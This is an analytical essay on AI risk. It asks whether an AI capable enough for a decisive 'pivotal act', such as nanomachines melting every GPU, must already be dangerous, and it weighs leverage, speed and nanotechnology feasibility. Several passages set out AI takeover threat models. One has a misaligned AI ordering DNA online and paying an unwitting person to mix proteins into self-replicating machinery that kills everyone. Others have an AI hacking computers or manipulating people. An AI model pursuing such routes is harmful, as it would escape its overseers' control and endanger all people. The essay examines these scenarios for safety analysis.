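# How leverage, speed and decisiveness in a test case affect judgements about the weakest dangerous AI

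## The question behind the test case, and the features that can be varied

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about whether the weakest AI able to do world-changing work would already be dangerous. If such an AI could still be too weak to do serious harm, its developers could be wrong about its aims without causing a disaster. If not, they would have to get its aims right before using it for that work. Much of the argument has centred on one example, in which an AI invents molecular nanotechnology and its operators use the invention in a single decisive act.

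Molecular nanotechnology is proposed machinery that would build products by placing atoms or molecules precisely. In most versions the machines could also copy themselves, so a small first batch could grow into a very large one. In a written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the sample task of building self-copying nanomachines that work in the open air and using them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train and run AI. Yudkowsky added that he did not plan to do this. He chose the example because it showed roughly how much power the real task would need. He had another act in mind, which he did not name, that would be easier to make safe.

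### Alignment, goals and pivotal acts

Alignment means making an AI's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Engineers usually get a machine right by watching it fail and repairing it, and they can do the same with an AI as long as people survive its failures. That stops working at the first critical try, the first time people run an AI so capable that nobody could correct a failure of its aims afterwards. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to handle most kinds of intellectual work) to be lethal, holds that people must solve alignment "at a minimum strength and difficulty level" and cannot all retreat to weaker, safer problems. The nanotechnology example shows roughly how high he thinks that minimum is.

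A goal-directed, or agentic, system chooses actions by searching for those that bring about a particular outcome in the world. In Yudkowsky's abstract description, the system predicts the result of a candidate action, scores that result, and looks for the candidate with the highest score. People do something like this when they get food, since the same person would take different steps in two different places but end up fed in both. Ngo treated being agentic as a matter of degree, meaning roughly having large-scale motives and being able to pursue them over long periods. In his sense, an AI might understand the world better than any human while being much less agentic. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely for systems that grow out of present methods, because he expected the same deep patterns of problem-solving to underlie both understanding and agency.

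A pivotal act is an action that greatly raises the chance of a good long-run outcome, usually by stopping others from building a destructive AI. A reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong deliberately defines the term narrowly. It compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, with red ones good and black ones bad. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, but one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is not, though it is highly desirable. The entry also excludes contributions that are only one of many to a large pool, such as general progress in mathematics.

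Asking for a pivotal act means asking for a large effect that depends little on anyone else's contribution. Ngo raised a related complaint in the conversation, that the framing "builds in doom by default", though he agreed to argue within it.

### Minimum useful and minimum dangerous capability

The minimum useful capability (U) is the lowest level of ability at which an AI can do the task in question. The minimum dangerous capability (D) is the lowest level at which an AI with the wrong aims could cause harm that humanity could not recover from. The LessWrong entry describes robotic cars malfunctioning all at once and running down pedestrians. Humanity recovers in that scenario, so even an AI that could cause this much harm, but nothing worse, would be below D.

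If U is lower than D, an AI in the band of ability between them can do the job and is also passively safe, meaning too weak to do harm of that order whatever it aims at. If U is equal to D or higher, there is no such band. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a forum digest of Yudkowsky's list, takes the second view, that "useful AGI will not be passively safe". It compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor, which is useful only at a power that also makes a meltdown possible, and so needs safety mechanisms.

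The nanotechnology case supports this view in three steps. First, the task has to be powerful, because work that leaves everyone else free to build a destructive AI does not remove the danger. Second, an AI that can invent self-copying machines for the open air must be able to model much of the physical world and search for designs by their effects on it. Third, that same ability could be used to produce machines that attack people instead of chips. Any AI that can do the task can therefore also do this damage, so U cannot lie below D. The argument relies heavily on the third step, where one invention serves for both the rescue and the catastrophe and acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

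U also depends on how demanding the task is. Yudkowsky remarked that if a rock could save the world, he could supply a very safe rock. *The first type of transformative AI?*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that technology rarely advances in large jumps, so systems short of AGI should already be able to cause a lot of change. This is a reason to expect a low U for less demanding work. The argument may well be right about economic change, but it does not follow that any of those systems could keep a destructive AI from being built, which is the task Yudkowsky had in mind.

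Treating ability as a single scale is a simplification. A system can be strong in one field and weak in another, as a chess program is, so two systems may have no natural order. It is more precise to describe each system by its profile of abilities. The claim that U is at least as high as D then becomes the claim that every profile sufficient for the task is also sufficient for catastrophe. A single profile sufficient for the task but not for catastrophe would refute it.

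The single scale is more misleading when abilities are less closely correlated. Yudkowsky used driving as an analogy, saying that nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones. He thought people who do not know what two skills have in common will overestimate how separable they are. Ngo replied that there is an opposite bias, since people who do not know the mechanisms behind different human abilities tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone ignorant of eyes and ears who assumes that any thinking being must both see and hear. Neither point establishes which abilities are inseparable, like driving red and blue cars, and which are separable, like sight and hearing. U and D are still convenient shorthand if one checks which abilities each task requires.

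### Five features of a case

The nanotechnology example combines several features that other world-changing work may lack. The table defines them and sets the example beside a new vaccine.

| Feature | What it measures | Nanomachines that melt every GPU | A new vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | The size of an effect relative to the number of actions, people and resources that produce it | Very high | High: a small team's design can protect many millions of people |
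| Speed | How little time passes between having the capability and its full effect, compared with the time others need to respond | Very high | Low: trials, manufacture and distribution take months or years |
| Decisiveness | The degree to which one step settles the outcome, so that later steps by anyone matter little | High | Low: trial results, public uptake and new strains can all change the outcome |
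| Reversibility | The degree to which people can undo or correct a step at acceptable cost | Low | Mixed: a regulator can halt the programme, but nobody can take back a dose |
| Number of actors | How many separate parties must take part or give consent | One, or very few | Many, from trial volunteers to clinics |

The vaccine example shows that leverage and speed are separate. A few people may design a vaccine that eventually has an enormous effect, but almost all the time goes on steps that a better design would not shorten much. (The leverage is smaller if the factories and clinics count as resources, so it helps to be clear about whose actions are being counted.) Speed also depends on the conditions around an invention. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI's transformative effects will come slowly, because societies have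 adopted past technologies slowly and unevenly. One could accept that forecast and still think AI systems are very capable. Speed is also relative to how quickly other people respond, so a process that takes two years is fast if governments need five to react.

A disaster can be irreversible without being decisive. The pedestrians killed by the malfunctioning cars can't be brought back, but humanity's future remains as open as before. The number of actors matters for a different reason from leverage, because it affects who can veto a project. A project that needs a thousand people under one manager has less leverage than one that needs ten, but no outsider can veto either. If a project needs the consent of ten governments, each of them can veto it.

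### Turning the knobs

We can test how much a conclusion depends on one feature of an example by changing only that feature and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett (1981) described this procedure in their reflections on the philosopher John Searle's essay *Minds, Brains and Programs*. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese following written rules that turn Chinese questions into Chinese answers. The person understands none of the exchange, and Searle concluded that running a program can never by itself amount to understanding.

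Hofstadter and Dennett treated Searle's story as one setting of a device with about five knobs. The knobs control the material of the simulation, how finely it copies the brain, its physical size, the size and nature of the being that runs it, and how fast that being works. Searle's settings were paper and symbols, the level of concepts and ideas, a room, a human-sized worker, and one operation every few seconds.

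They then turned to the philosopher John Haugeland's version, in which a woman's neurons can no longer pass signals to one another and a tiny, extremely fast demon does it for them by tickling each synapse at the right moment. Searle granted that this woman's neurons still had what thinking requires. So Hofstadter and Dennett changed only size and speed, enlarging her brain to the size of the Earth so that a human-sized demon could do the work at a human pace. The pattern of activity is unchanged, so in their view a reader who credited the woman with thought in the small, fast version should still do so in the large, slow one. A reader who now hesitates has learned that size and pace were influencing the judgement.

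Dennett called such stories "intuition pumps". *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay on his method, quotes him crediting Hofstadter with the advice to "turn all the knobs". It also quotes the test the two men proposed, which is to find out "which features of the narrative are doing the work" and to distrust the conclusion if it depends on the oversimplifications. Dennett later applied the method to a story in which scientists design a man, Mr. Puppet, to be a psychopath, and readers are supposed to excuse him for his crimes. He first picked out the scientists' evil intent as a feature to adjust. A reader might be reacting to the villains in the background more than to the fact that Mr. Puppet was designed.

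Searle was not persuaded. In a 1982 exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, he held that size was irrelevant to his argument, since even a system as big as the Library of Congress would have no way of attaching meanings to its symbols. His reply shows a limit of the method, whether or not his own argument succeeds. Changing a feature can weaken an argument only if some step of the argument relied on that feature, so a reader's comfort with the new version is little evidence that the argument fails.

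One of Yudkowsky's claims might hold even if the example changes. He told Ngo that asking the sixteenth century for a single mRNA vaccine would not be much different from asking for an enormous number of them, because making even one requires the same underlying facilities. If AI is similar, asking for a smaller effect will barely change U. Ngo answered that an AI can have a little or a lot of the ability to reason about its effects on the world, and that training might determine how much. They did not resolve this, and a slower or smaller example cannot resolve it unless one also looks at what the AI must do in each case.

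### Why a slower case need not be a safer one

Changing a feature can move U, D or both. Suppose that, on an invented scale from 0 to 100, the nanotechnology act requires 70 and unrecoverable harm requires 60. If a slower programme of many small improvements requires only 40, an AI between 40 and 60 could do useful work and remain passively safe. This is the hopeful reading of slow cases.

However, D may change too. Slow work that involves many people could place the AI inside companies and public services for years. An AI with the wrong aims that already holds such positions may need less ability to do lasting harm than one that starts out confined to a laboratory, so D could fall, and if it falls to 35 the band disappears. D could also rise, since with more people involved, someone may be more likely to notice a problem in time to stop it. U may not fall either. Work that depends on winning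 many people's consent may require a detailed grasp of human psychology, and Yudkowsky counted modelling people in great detail as more dangerous than engineering nanosystems.

D depends on everything an AI could do, including things that nobody assigned to it. If molecular nanotechnology is feasible, an AI assigned to slow work such as drug trials might still be able to invent it, and D would then be no higher than in the original example. A slow case raises D only if the routes to catastrophe are slow too, or if people can block the fast ones.

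## Molecular nanotechnology: where the leverage and speed come from

The leverage and speed in the nanotechnology case come from the supposition that a machine could build most things, including a copy of itself. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and developed it technically in *Nanosystems* (1992). If such a machine existed, a few people could start with one and end up with billions, so the size of the effect would depend very little on the size of the group. The speed would depend on how long one machine took to make another.

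### One machine and its copies

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces Drexler's description of a machine he called an assembler. It looks like a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A tape carries instructions as a pattern of bumps, conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm moves each molecule into place on a growing structure, where it bonds. The assembler needs raw materials and energy, and its tape has to describe every part of the machine, including the tape itself.

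Drexler estimated the copying time from the number of atoms in the machine and the rate at which it works. Each arm has about a million atoms and a simple computer adds roughly 100 million. The total is less than 150 million, which he raised to one billion to leave a margin for error. He chose a rate of a million atoms per second because a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules per second. At that rate, a billion atoms take 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes.

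The enzyme comparison is the weaker part of this argument, because an enzyme repeats one reaction on one kind of molecule, whereas an assembler would have to change tools and put different groups of atoms in different places. But if the machine had only 150 million atoms, the arm could work at about a seventh of the assumed rate and still finish in 1,000 seconds.

If every machine copies itself, and τ is the time the population takes to double, then the time needed to grow from N₀ machines to N is

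t = τ × log₂(N / N₀)

Drexler's figure of over 68 billion machines after ten hours is correct, because ten hours contain 36 doubling periods of 1,000 seconds and 2³⁶ is 68,719,476,736. His claim that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day is also correct if the average atom weighs as much as carbon. A billion-atom machine would then weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg, and a ton of them would take about 66 doublings, or a little over 18 hours.

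In the formula, the doubling time matters more than the size of the goal. A goal a thousand times larger adds only ten doublings, but the total time is proportional to the doubling time. With a doubling time of one month, growth from one machine to 69 billion takes three years.

Estimates of the doubling time vary. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, put the minimum at roughly 100 seconds for a simpler machine of about 70 million atoms. *Nanosystems* describes a different design, a desktop factory in which no single device can copy itself. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, tiny machines join molecules into blocks and larger machines join the blocks, through ten stages. The factory weighs about a kilogram and makes a kilogram of product in about an hour, so it could copy itself in about an hour if it could make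 all its own parts. Freitas cites *Nanosystems* for a doubling time of 1,000 seconds.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | 36 doublings (one unit to 69 billion) | Ten further doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | Freitas's minimum for a simple machine | 1 hour | 17 minutes |
| 1,000 seconds | Drexler's assembler of 1986 | 10 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 hour | The desktop factory in *Nanosystems* | 36 hours | 10 hours |
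| 1 month | An invented slow case | 3 years | 10 months |

Almost all the leverage comes from copying the machines. Phoenix (2003) points out in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that a single small fabricator working at a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to build one gram. After 36 doublings, the machines could together build that gram in about eight days. Another 20 doublings would take less than six hours and cut the build time to under a second.

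The speed comes from small size. Drexler reasoned that an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can move back and forth about fifty million times as often. Large machines could also copy themselves, in principle, and would have the same kind of leverage. But Freitas and Merkle estimate that a large self-copying factory would spend 2 to 20 years growing before it became productive, and they doubt that anyone would invest in one. For machines that copy themselves in 1,000 seconds, they put a millionfold increase at two and a half days. (Twenty uninterrupted doublings would take less than six hours, so their figure is either cautious or mistaken.)

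Drexler himself limited the claim that an assembler could build most things. Freitas and Merkle quote him as writing that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". This limit matters less for the test case than for his wider hopes about manufacturing, because a decisive act requires only machines that can build themselves and one other product.

### What would stop the growth

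Growth at this rate can't last long. Drexler calculates that the machines would weigh as much as the Earth after about 138 doublings, or 38 hours. Freitas and Merkle reproduce one version of his illustration in which the machines float in a special chemical bath and can copy themselves only while it lasts. They add that real machines would probably wear out after some number of copies, or that their operators would divert them to other work.

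A machine that could feed on the open environment would not need a bath to supply its materials. Freitas asked how quickly such machines could turn all living matter into copies of themselves, an outcome often called grey goo. If copying time were the only limit and each copy took 100 seconds, the conversion would take about two hours. He estimated that other limits would slow this down, since machines drifting on the wind from one starting point would need about a month to spread everywhere, and a shortage of sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long.

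Waste heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machinery releases a quantity of heat, E, of about 100 megajoules. If the Earth can radiate P extra joules per second into space without passing some chosen temperature, the machines can add at most P/E kilograms per second. Their mass doubles at regular intervals until they reach that rate. After that, it grows by a constant amount each second, so each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before.

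In one of Freitas's examples, the machines copy themselves in 100 seconds and the Earth's average surface temperature is allowed to rise to 300 kelvin, or 27 °C. Heat starts to limit their growth when they weigh about 5 × 10¹⁰ kg, which is 0.001% of all living matter. The remaining 17 or so doublings take about seven months. His best-known figure, about 20 months, is for a slower process that would warm the Earth by only about 4 °C. By his own formula, however, 20 months covers only the last doubling, and the earlier ones would bring the total to more than three years.

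These times shrink in proportion if the machines waste less energy. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, which would make the heat-limited stage a thousand times shorter. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this, and he pointed out that even after eons of evolution, living things use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon.

The most important number in this analysis for the test case is the 0.001%, which amounts to fifty million tonnes of machinery. In Freitas's example, a single machine could grow to that mass in two or three hours if it had enough material within reach. A plan to destroy chips or kill people would presumably need much less. Freitas calculated the months and years for consuming the biosphere, so they do not show that a more selective act would be slow.

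Freitas described a faster scenario, in which airborne machines use sunlight to build copies of themselves from the air. He estimated that they could blot out the sun worldwide in about two days, with about three and a half hours between the first measurable dimming and full darkness. He also thought such machines would be very difficult to build, since they would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Finney (2000), replying to his paper in an email discussion, questioned whether this was possible at all, because most of the larger designs included heavier elements.

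Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would catch each of these scenarios early, and that defenders could then stop it. Freitas and Merkle repeat that countermeasures should be feasible, though they would take significant effort to develop and deploy. But the defences Freitas had in mind use nanotechnology about as sophisticated as the attacker's, while the test case assumes that only one AI, or one group using it, has this technology. Because speed is relative to how quickly others can respond, his conclusion mostly does not apply to the test case.

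### Developing the first machine

Every figure so far starts from a machine that already works. Before that comes a period of development, from the moment an AI is able to begin the research to the moment the first machine copies itself. The total time is

T = T(development) + τ × log₂(N)

Development time and growth time are largely independent. If development takes ten years and growth takes ten hours, growth accounts for about 0.01% of the total, and making it ten times faster would save only nine hours. A slow development period also gives no indication of how fast growth would be once it began.

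The nanotechnology case looks extremely fast if we count from when the first machine works. If we count from when the AI is able to begin the research, other people might have years to act, provided they know about the research. The growth itself would give them very little warning, because with a doubling time of 1,000 seconds, half of the final mass appears in the last 17 minutes.

Drexler's calculations were meant to show what physics permits, not how long development would take. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Drexler's description of this work as "exploratory engineering", which studies "the timeless implications of known physical law" and not "the time-bound consequences of human actions". Drexler compares it with the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed that rockets could leave the Earth long before anyone could build one that did. Phoenix judged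 that earlier proposals for combining many small fabricators, including Drexler's, had too little detail to estimate how difficult they would be in practice. Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* reports that by 1998 only a little research aimed at actual assembler design had begun.

Drexler thought people might reach molecular nanotechnology in steps. In *Molecular engineering* (1981), he proposed starting with proteins. Cells already assemble proteins from coded instructions, and a protein folds into a shape that depends on its sequence. If chemists learned to design proteins that fold as intended, they could make molecular parts, and the parts could form machinery that holds reactive groups of atoms in exact positions. That machinery could then make devices to complex atomic specifications. In *Engines of Creation*, he expected protein machines to build a second generation of machines from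 tougher materials.

Each stage on this path produces something people can test and probably use. Examples in the 1981 paper include better computing devices and better ways to manipulate biological materials. The early part of the path has gone well. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the folded structures of many proteins with high accuracy, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognised both that work and the computational design of new proteins. Most of the disagreement is about the later step, from proteins to stiff machinery that can build more of itself.

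### Yudkowsky's lower bound

The second item in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) summarizes this path. An AI gets access to the internet and orders custom DNA and proteins from commercial suppliers. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins. The proteins form a first-stage factory, which builds more capable machinery. That machinery copies itself using sunlight and elements from the air, spreads around the world, and kills everyone at the same moment.

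Drexler's path and Yudkowsky's both begin with proteins. Drexler imagined people learning from each stage before designing the next, but Yudkowsky's AI designs everything before it places the order. Almost all the development happens as computation inside the AI, and only the growth happens in the outside world, so there is no long series of failed prototypes for anyone to notice.

Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound on what a much smarter mind could do and does not offer it as a forecast. If he can think of a way to kill everyone, a better thinker should be able to find one at least as good and probably better. On this view, a flaw in one step doesn't show that people are safe, just as a beginner who spots a flaw in his own chess plan learns little about how a grandmaster would beat him.

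The reasoning is sound if the plan would work, but a plan that would fail sets no lower bound, however clever the mind attempting it. Yudkowsky needs one lower bound on what nanomachines could do and another on how well an AI could develop them without a long series of experiments. He supports the first by pointing to detailed analysis of what physics allows, of the kind *Nanosystems* provides. Exploratory engineering does not address the second, which concerns the development period, so someone could accept every number in Drexler's book and still doubt that any mind could go from an email to a working factory.

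Yudkowsky's broader claim is that a sufficiently capable mind with even a moderate channel of influence on the world could become independent of human infrastructure. Nanotechnology is the concrete example he usually gives. A reader can reject this plan and still accept the broader claim, but would then need some other support for it.

### The chemical objections and the laboratory record

The best-known attack on Drexler came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize. In September 2001, *Scientific American* published an article by each of them. In *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*, Drexler predicted that tiny robots would revolutionise manufacturing. Smalley replied that the chemistry would not allow it. He argued that controlling a reaction requires controlling all the atoms around it, and that there is no room there for so many manipulators. He called this the "fat fingers"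 problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom bonds to the tool carrying it and fails to come off.

Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers that gripped individual atoms. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in chosen positions, where they would react. Enzymes do something similar, and so do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins. In a further exchange, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes can carry out precise chemistry. But he said that they work in water, and he doubted that anything like them could make the materials Drexler wanted. He also argued that pushing two molecules together does not generally make them react in the desired way. Drexler replied that his factories would contain neither enzymes nor water, and that controlling the positions of molecules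 could steer reactions without them.

Both men were partly right. The ribosome builds complicated products from instructions, so no general law prevents molecular machinery from doing so. But building diamond with dry, stiff machinery requires different reactions, and the ribosome does not show that those would work. Neither man could cite an experiment that settled the matter.

Freitas and Merkle started a collaboration in the early 2000s to advance molecular nanotechnology through mechanosynthesis, which uses mechanical force to bring reactive molecules together in exact positions. They planned to place atoms on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could make another factory. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

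The collaboration simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The pair bonded to the surface easily, but when the tool pulled away, the pair could just as well come with it. In the first molecular simulations, a tool with a germanium tip failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. This is an instance of Smalley's sticky-fingers problem. In a later and more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, so the difficulty may depend on the design, or on the simulation. The researchers also found that two loaded tools could fuse if they met, and that a tool could be ruined by picking up hydrogen from its neighbour.

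Only one experimental team joined the collaboration. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had criticized Drexler's proposals but thought the idea deserved a test. His group began work in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but got only a few poorly resolved images. Without a clear image, nobody could tell whether an atom had landed in the right place. When a microscope's tip gets damaged on silicon, researchers can often repair it by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they have to take the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. The group switched to silicon and used mechanical force to flip a structure on the surface between two states.

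Other work with individual atoms and molecules has gone better. In 1990 IBM researchers spelled the company's initials in xenon atoms. Chemists have since made molecular lifts and axles, and a molecule that can pick up a cargo, move it and put it down when the acidity of the solution changes. Biologists have folded DNA into devices that target tumours in mice. None of these can build a copy of itself from simple chemicals. In 2023 Moriarty said that researchers had yet to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. He explained that picking up an atom and putting it down reliably is much harder than sliding it across a surface.

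A computational physicist who surveyed this record in the same year guessed that Drexler's kind of factory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. Earlier optimistic forecasts have done badly. In 1995 Drexler gave a rough date of 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed no later than 2010. Still, the record mostly shows how fast a small and poorly funded group of humans made progress on one material. It is good evidence that development would take people a long time, but weaker evidence about an AI that could think much better than people, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind.

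### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The most serious objection is that no amount of intelligence makes up for missing data. A competent engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time because other people have already measured how each chip behaves. Nobody has taken these measurements for the parts of a self-copying nanomachine. An AI would have to learn how those parts behave, which critics say means running experiments, building prototypes and finding out why they failed. For now, that would require people in well-equipped laboratories.

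An AI might try to simulate the parts, since physicists already know the relevant laws. The obstacle is the amount of computation. A full quantum description of N electrons, using a grid with K points in each direction, needs about K³ᴺ numbers. For 28 electrons and a very coarse grid of ten points, that is 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations, which give up some accuracy to save time. One fast method can handle 1,000 electrons in about 16 hours on a machine where a more accurate one would take two years. Even the more accurate method has missed some basic properties of simple materials by around 10%. An error of that size does little harm if the aim is to pick out promising materials for a laboratory to test, but it could ruin a machine that has to work the first time.

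In answer to a version of this argument, Yudkowsky recalled people telling him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not work out how proteins fold, because the process depends on a great many weak forces in delicate balance. AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near a superintelligence, later did it for proteins in general. He adds that someone designing a machine has an easier task than a biologist, who has to explain whatever proteins evolution produced, because the designer can choose parts that fold and fit together in unusually predictable ways.

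A designer can choose cases that are easy to compute, which weakens the argument that the work would take too much computation. The designer does not need to simulate every possible material, or a whole machine atom by atom. Electronic engineers study a single transistor in detail and then use a simple model of it when they design a circuit. An AI could do the same with a small set of molecular parts, and check its approximations against the many measurements chemists have already published.

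AlphaFold supports Yudkowsky's case less than it first appears to. It needed few new experiments because it learned from a large database of protein structures that experimenters had built up over decades. No similar database exists for stiff, self-copying machinery. The example therefore favours an AI that stays close to biology for as long as it can, and gives less reason to expect that the AI could move to a new kind of machine without any trials.

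A more moderate reply doesn't require the AIs to get everything right in one attempt. It depends on how much thinking, computation and experiment the task would need, and how much of each a very large number of highly capable AIs could supply. Human researchers have done only a few experiments of the relevant kind. If the AIs had laboratories, chose each experiment well and learned more from each result, they might do in a few years what would take people a century. One proponent put the chance of some very powerful self-copying nanotechnology at about 50%, and the chance that it would use diamond-like materials at only about 5%. He said both numbers were guesses.

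The critic answered that laboratory work takes time. Someone has to order parts, prepare samples and maintain the equipment, and a long simulation can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. An automated laboratory would avoid some of this, but people would first have to build it, which might take years. His opponent thought that people following an AI's instructions would work much faster than ordinary researchers, and that such a laboratory might take less than a year or two to build. They disagreed partly because the critic had in mind an AI that must hide what it is doing, while his opponent was imagining one with the open support of a whole country.

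That difference affects both the minimum useful capability (U) and the minimum dangerous capability (D). If experiments are unavoidable, an AI needs laboratories as well as intelligence, and laboratories are harder to get in secret than with its operators' help. The same AI might then be able to develop nanotechnology for its operators but not against their wishes, which would put U below D as long as they kept it away from laboratories. But if they ask it to develop nanotechnology for a decisive act, they have to give it laboratories, which removes most of the protection. Some people who doubt one-shot nanotechnology therefore also think nanotechnology would be one of the worst tasks to give an early AI. They would rather delay it for years and use the time to study the AI and correct its aims.

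How long such a delay could last depends on robotics and automated manufacturing as well as on the AI. Factories that can make unfamiliar machines without much retooling, or robots that can run a chemistry laboratory, would remove much of the need for human help. Ordinary progress in nanoscience would too, because an AI would not have to test parts for which researchers had already published measurements.

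## Destroying every GPU with nanomachines: the argument for one decisive act

Yudkowsky does not expect anyone to have years to study an early AI before giving it dangerous work. In his conversation with Ngo, he estimated that once people can build AGI that would destroy the world if run with enough computing power, only a very few developers will have it for the first three months to two years. During that period, they could still choose not to run it with that much computing power. Afterwards, too many others will have it. He regarded even this as the best case, because it assumes that people have already overcome many of the social difficulties.

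The argument for a single decisive act starts from this deadline. Yudkowsky made part of it to Ngo and part of it in his 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. He also asked readers of the conversation not to present any one point in it as his main argument, since what he talks about depends on what the other person doubts. Put in order, the claims run as follows:

1. For three months to two years after world-destroying AI becomes possible, only a few developers will have it.
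2. After that, many will have it, and sooner or later one of them will run it at a level that kills everyone.
3. Agreements and other measures that people could manage without such an AI will not prevent this, so someone who has the AI must use it to do so within the window.
4. Only a very large act will be enough, because it has to stop every other developer, including those who don't want to stop.
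5. Any AI able to carry out such an act could also kill everyone if its aims were wrong.
6. The developers cannot learn by trial and error at that level, because the first serious failure of the AI's aims leaves nobody to try again.

If all six are true, the developers must align an AI that is already dangerous, on the first attempt, before the window closes. The minimum useful capability (U) is then no lower than the minimum dangerous capability (D).

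Yudkowsky expects others to catch up because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He guessed that five more groups would be able to destroy the world two years after the first. Over time, weaker groups could do it with a smaller share of the world's computing power. Restraint by all the most powerful developers would only delay this, unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely around the world.

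The last claim is about the first critical try, and Yudkowsky gives several examples of an AI that has reached this point. One has permission to build nanomachines. Another has no permission but can get online and pay someone to mix the ingredients. Other examples don't involve nanotechnology, such as an AI that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or one that can manipulate people like machinery and has any two-way contact with them. He agrees that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand.

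If the nanomachines simply didn't work, everyone would survive and the group could in principle try again. Yudkowsky has separate reasons for thinking that it could not do so very often. He thinks an AI can't learn to build nanotechnology from a million failed attempts, because each would cost too much, and that other people would notice a thousand failed attempts to burn all the GPUs. Being noticed matters mainly if other people would oppose the act, since a vaccine programme, for example, can fail in public many times and carry on.

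### What the GPU example measures

Yudkowsky thought melting the GPUs would be a poor choice of act. Machines searching for chips in the open air would meet an enormous variety of conditions, and making sure they did only what their operators wanted would take a great deal of alignment work. He also thought every sufficiently powerful act, including the easier one he would not name, was outside the Overton window, the range of policies people will seriously consider. With the GPU example, he could tell anyone outraged by it that he had no plan to do it.

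In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky called his example of burning all GPUs with nanomachines a mild overestimate of the power needed for a decisive act. He explained that if it were not an overestimate, burning all GPUs would be the smallest act that worked, and he could no longer deny that he was recommending it.

This caveat matters because the claim that every sufficient act is dangerous needs a lower limit on U, and an overestimate gives only an upper limit. Suppose again that the GPU act requires an ability of 70 on an invented scale and unrecoverable harm requires 60. An AI that can do the unnamed act is still dangerous if that act requires 65, but could be passively safe if it requires 55. The word "mild" suggests that Yudkowsky believes the requirement is something like 65, but nobody else can check, because he has not described the act.

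### The guarded definition of a pivotal act

The LessWrong entry with the card comparison comes from *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about mathematics and AI alignment. The Arbital entry defines pivotal acts as actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". "Pivotal" originally also covered disasters of the same size, but by late 2021 researchers used it only for good events that secure a win or make one much more likely.

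The entry calls this a guarded definition, meaning that people should be especially careful not to stretch it. It gives the example of a funder who offers grants for AI safety. An applicant might prefer to write about truck drivers losing their jobs to automation, because they know how to finish that paper. To make it sound relevant, they could argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slower growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step might be true, but truck drivers' jobs are only one of many influences on growth, and growth is only one of many influences on whether countries get along, so the job losses would have very little effect on an arms race.

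Arbital also excludes curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers) and making a billion dollars on the stock market. Curing cancer would be wonderful, but it would not bring the alignment problem any closer to being solved.

In the card comparison, red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are bad ones. A cure for cancer is an ordinary card, because the dealing continues and the next ace may still be black. Voice assistants and chess programs are ordinary cards too, however many of them companies build first. A card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not be significant either. A joker that permanently kept every ace out of play would be hugely significant, though according to the entry it would not necessarily be good.

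However, an act can be pivotal without settling the final outcome. In one of Arbital's examples, developers have an AI that can build nanotechnology, but they keep it from modelling human minds in detail. The AI makes a brain-scanning device, which its operators use to copy fifty researchers into software and run them 10,000 times faster than normal. Even in three months, the shortest version of Yudkowsky's window, each researcher would have 2,500 years to think. They might still fail to solve alignment, but the entry counts the act as pivotal because they would no longer be in an equal race with everyone else.

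By this definition, a pivotal act must have high leverage, but it does not have to be fast, secret or done by a small group. Arbital's borderline cases include a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies, and a widely used gene therapy that raises everyone to the equivalent of an IQ of at least 120. Both would need a great many people to cooperate and would probably take years.

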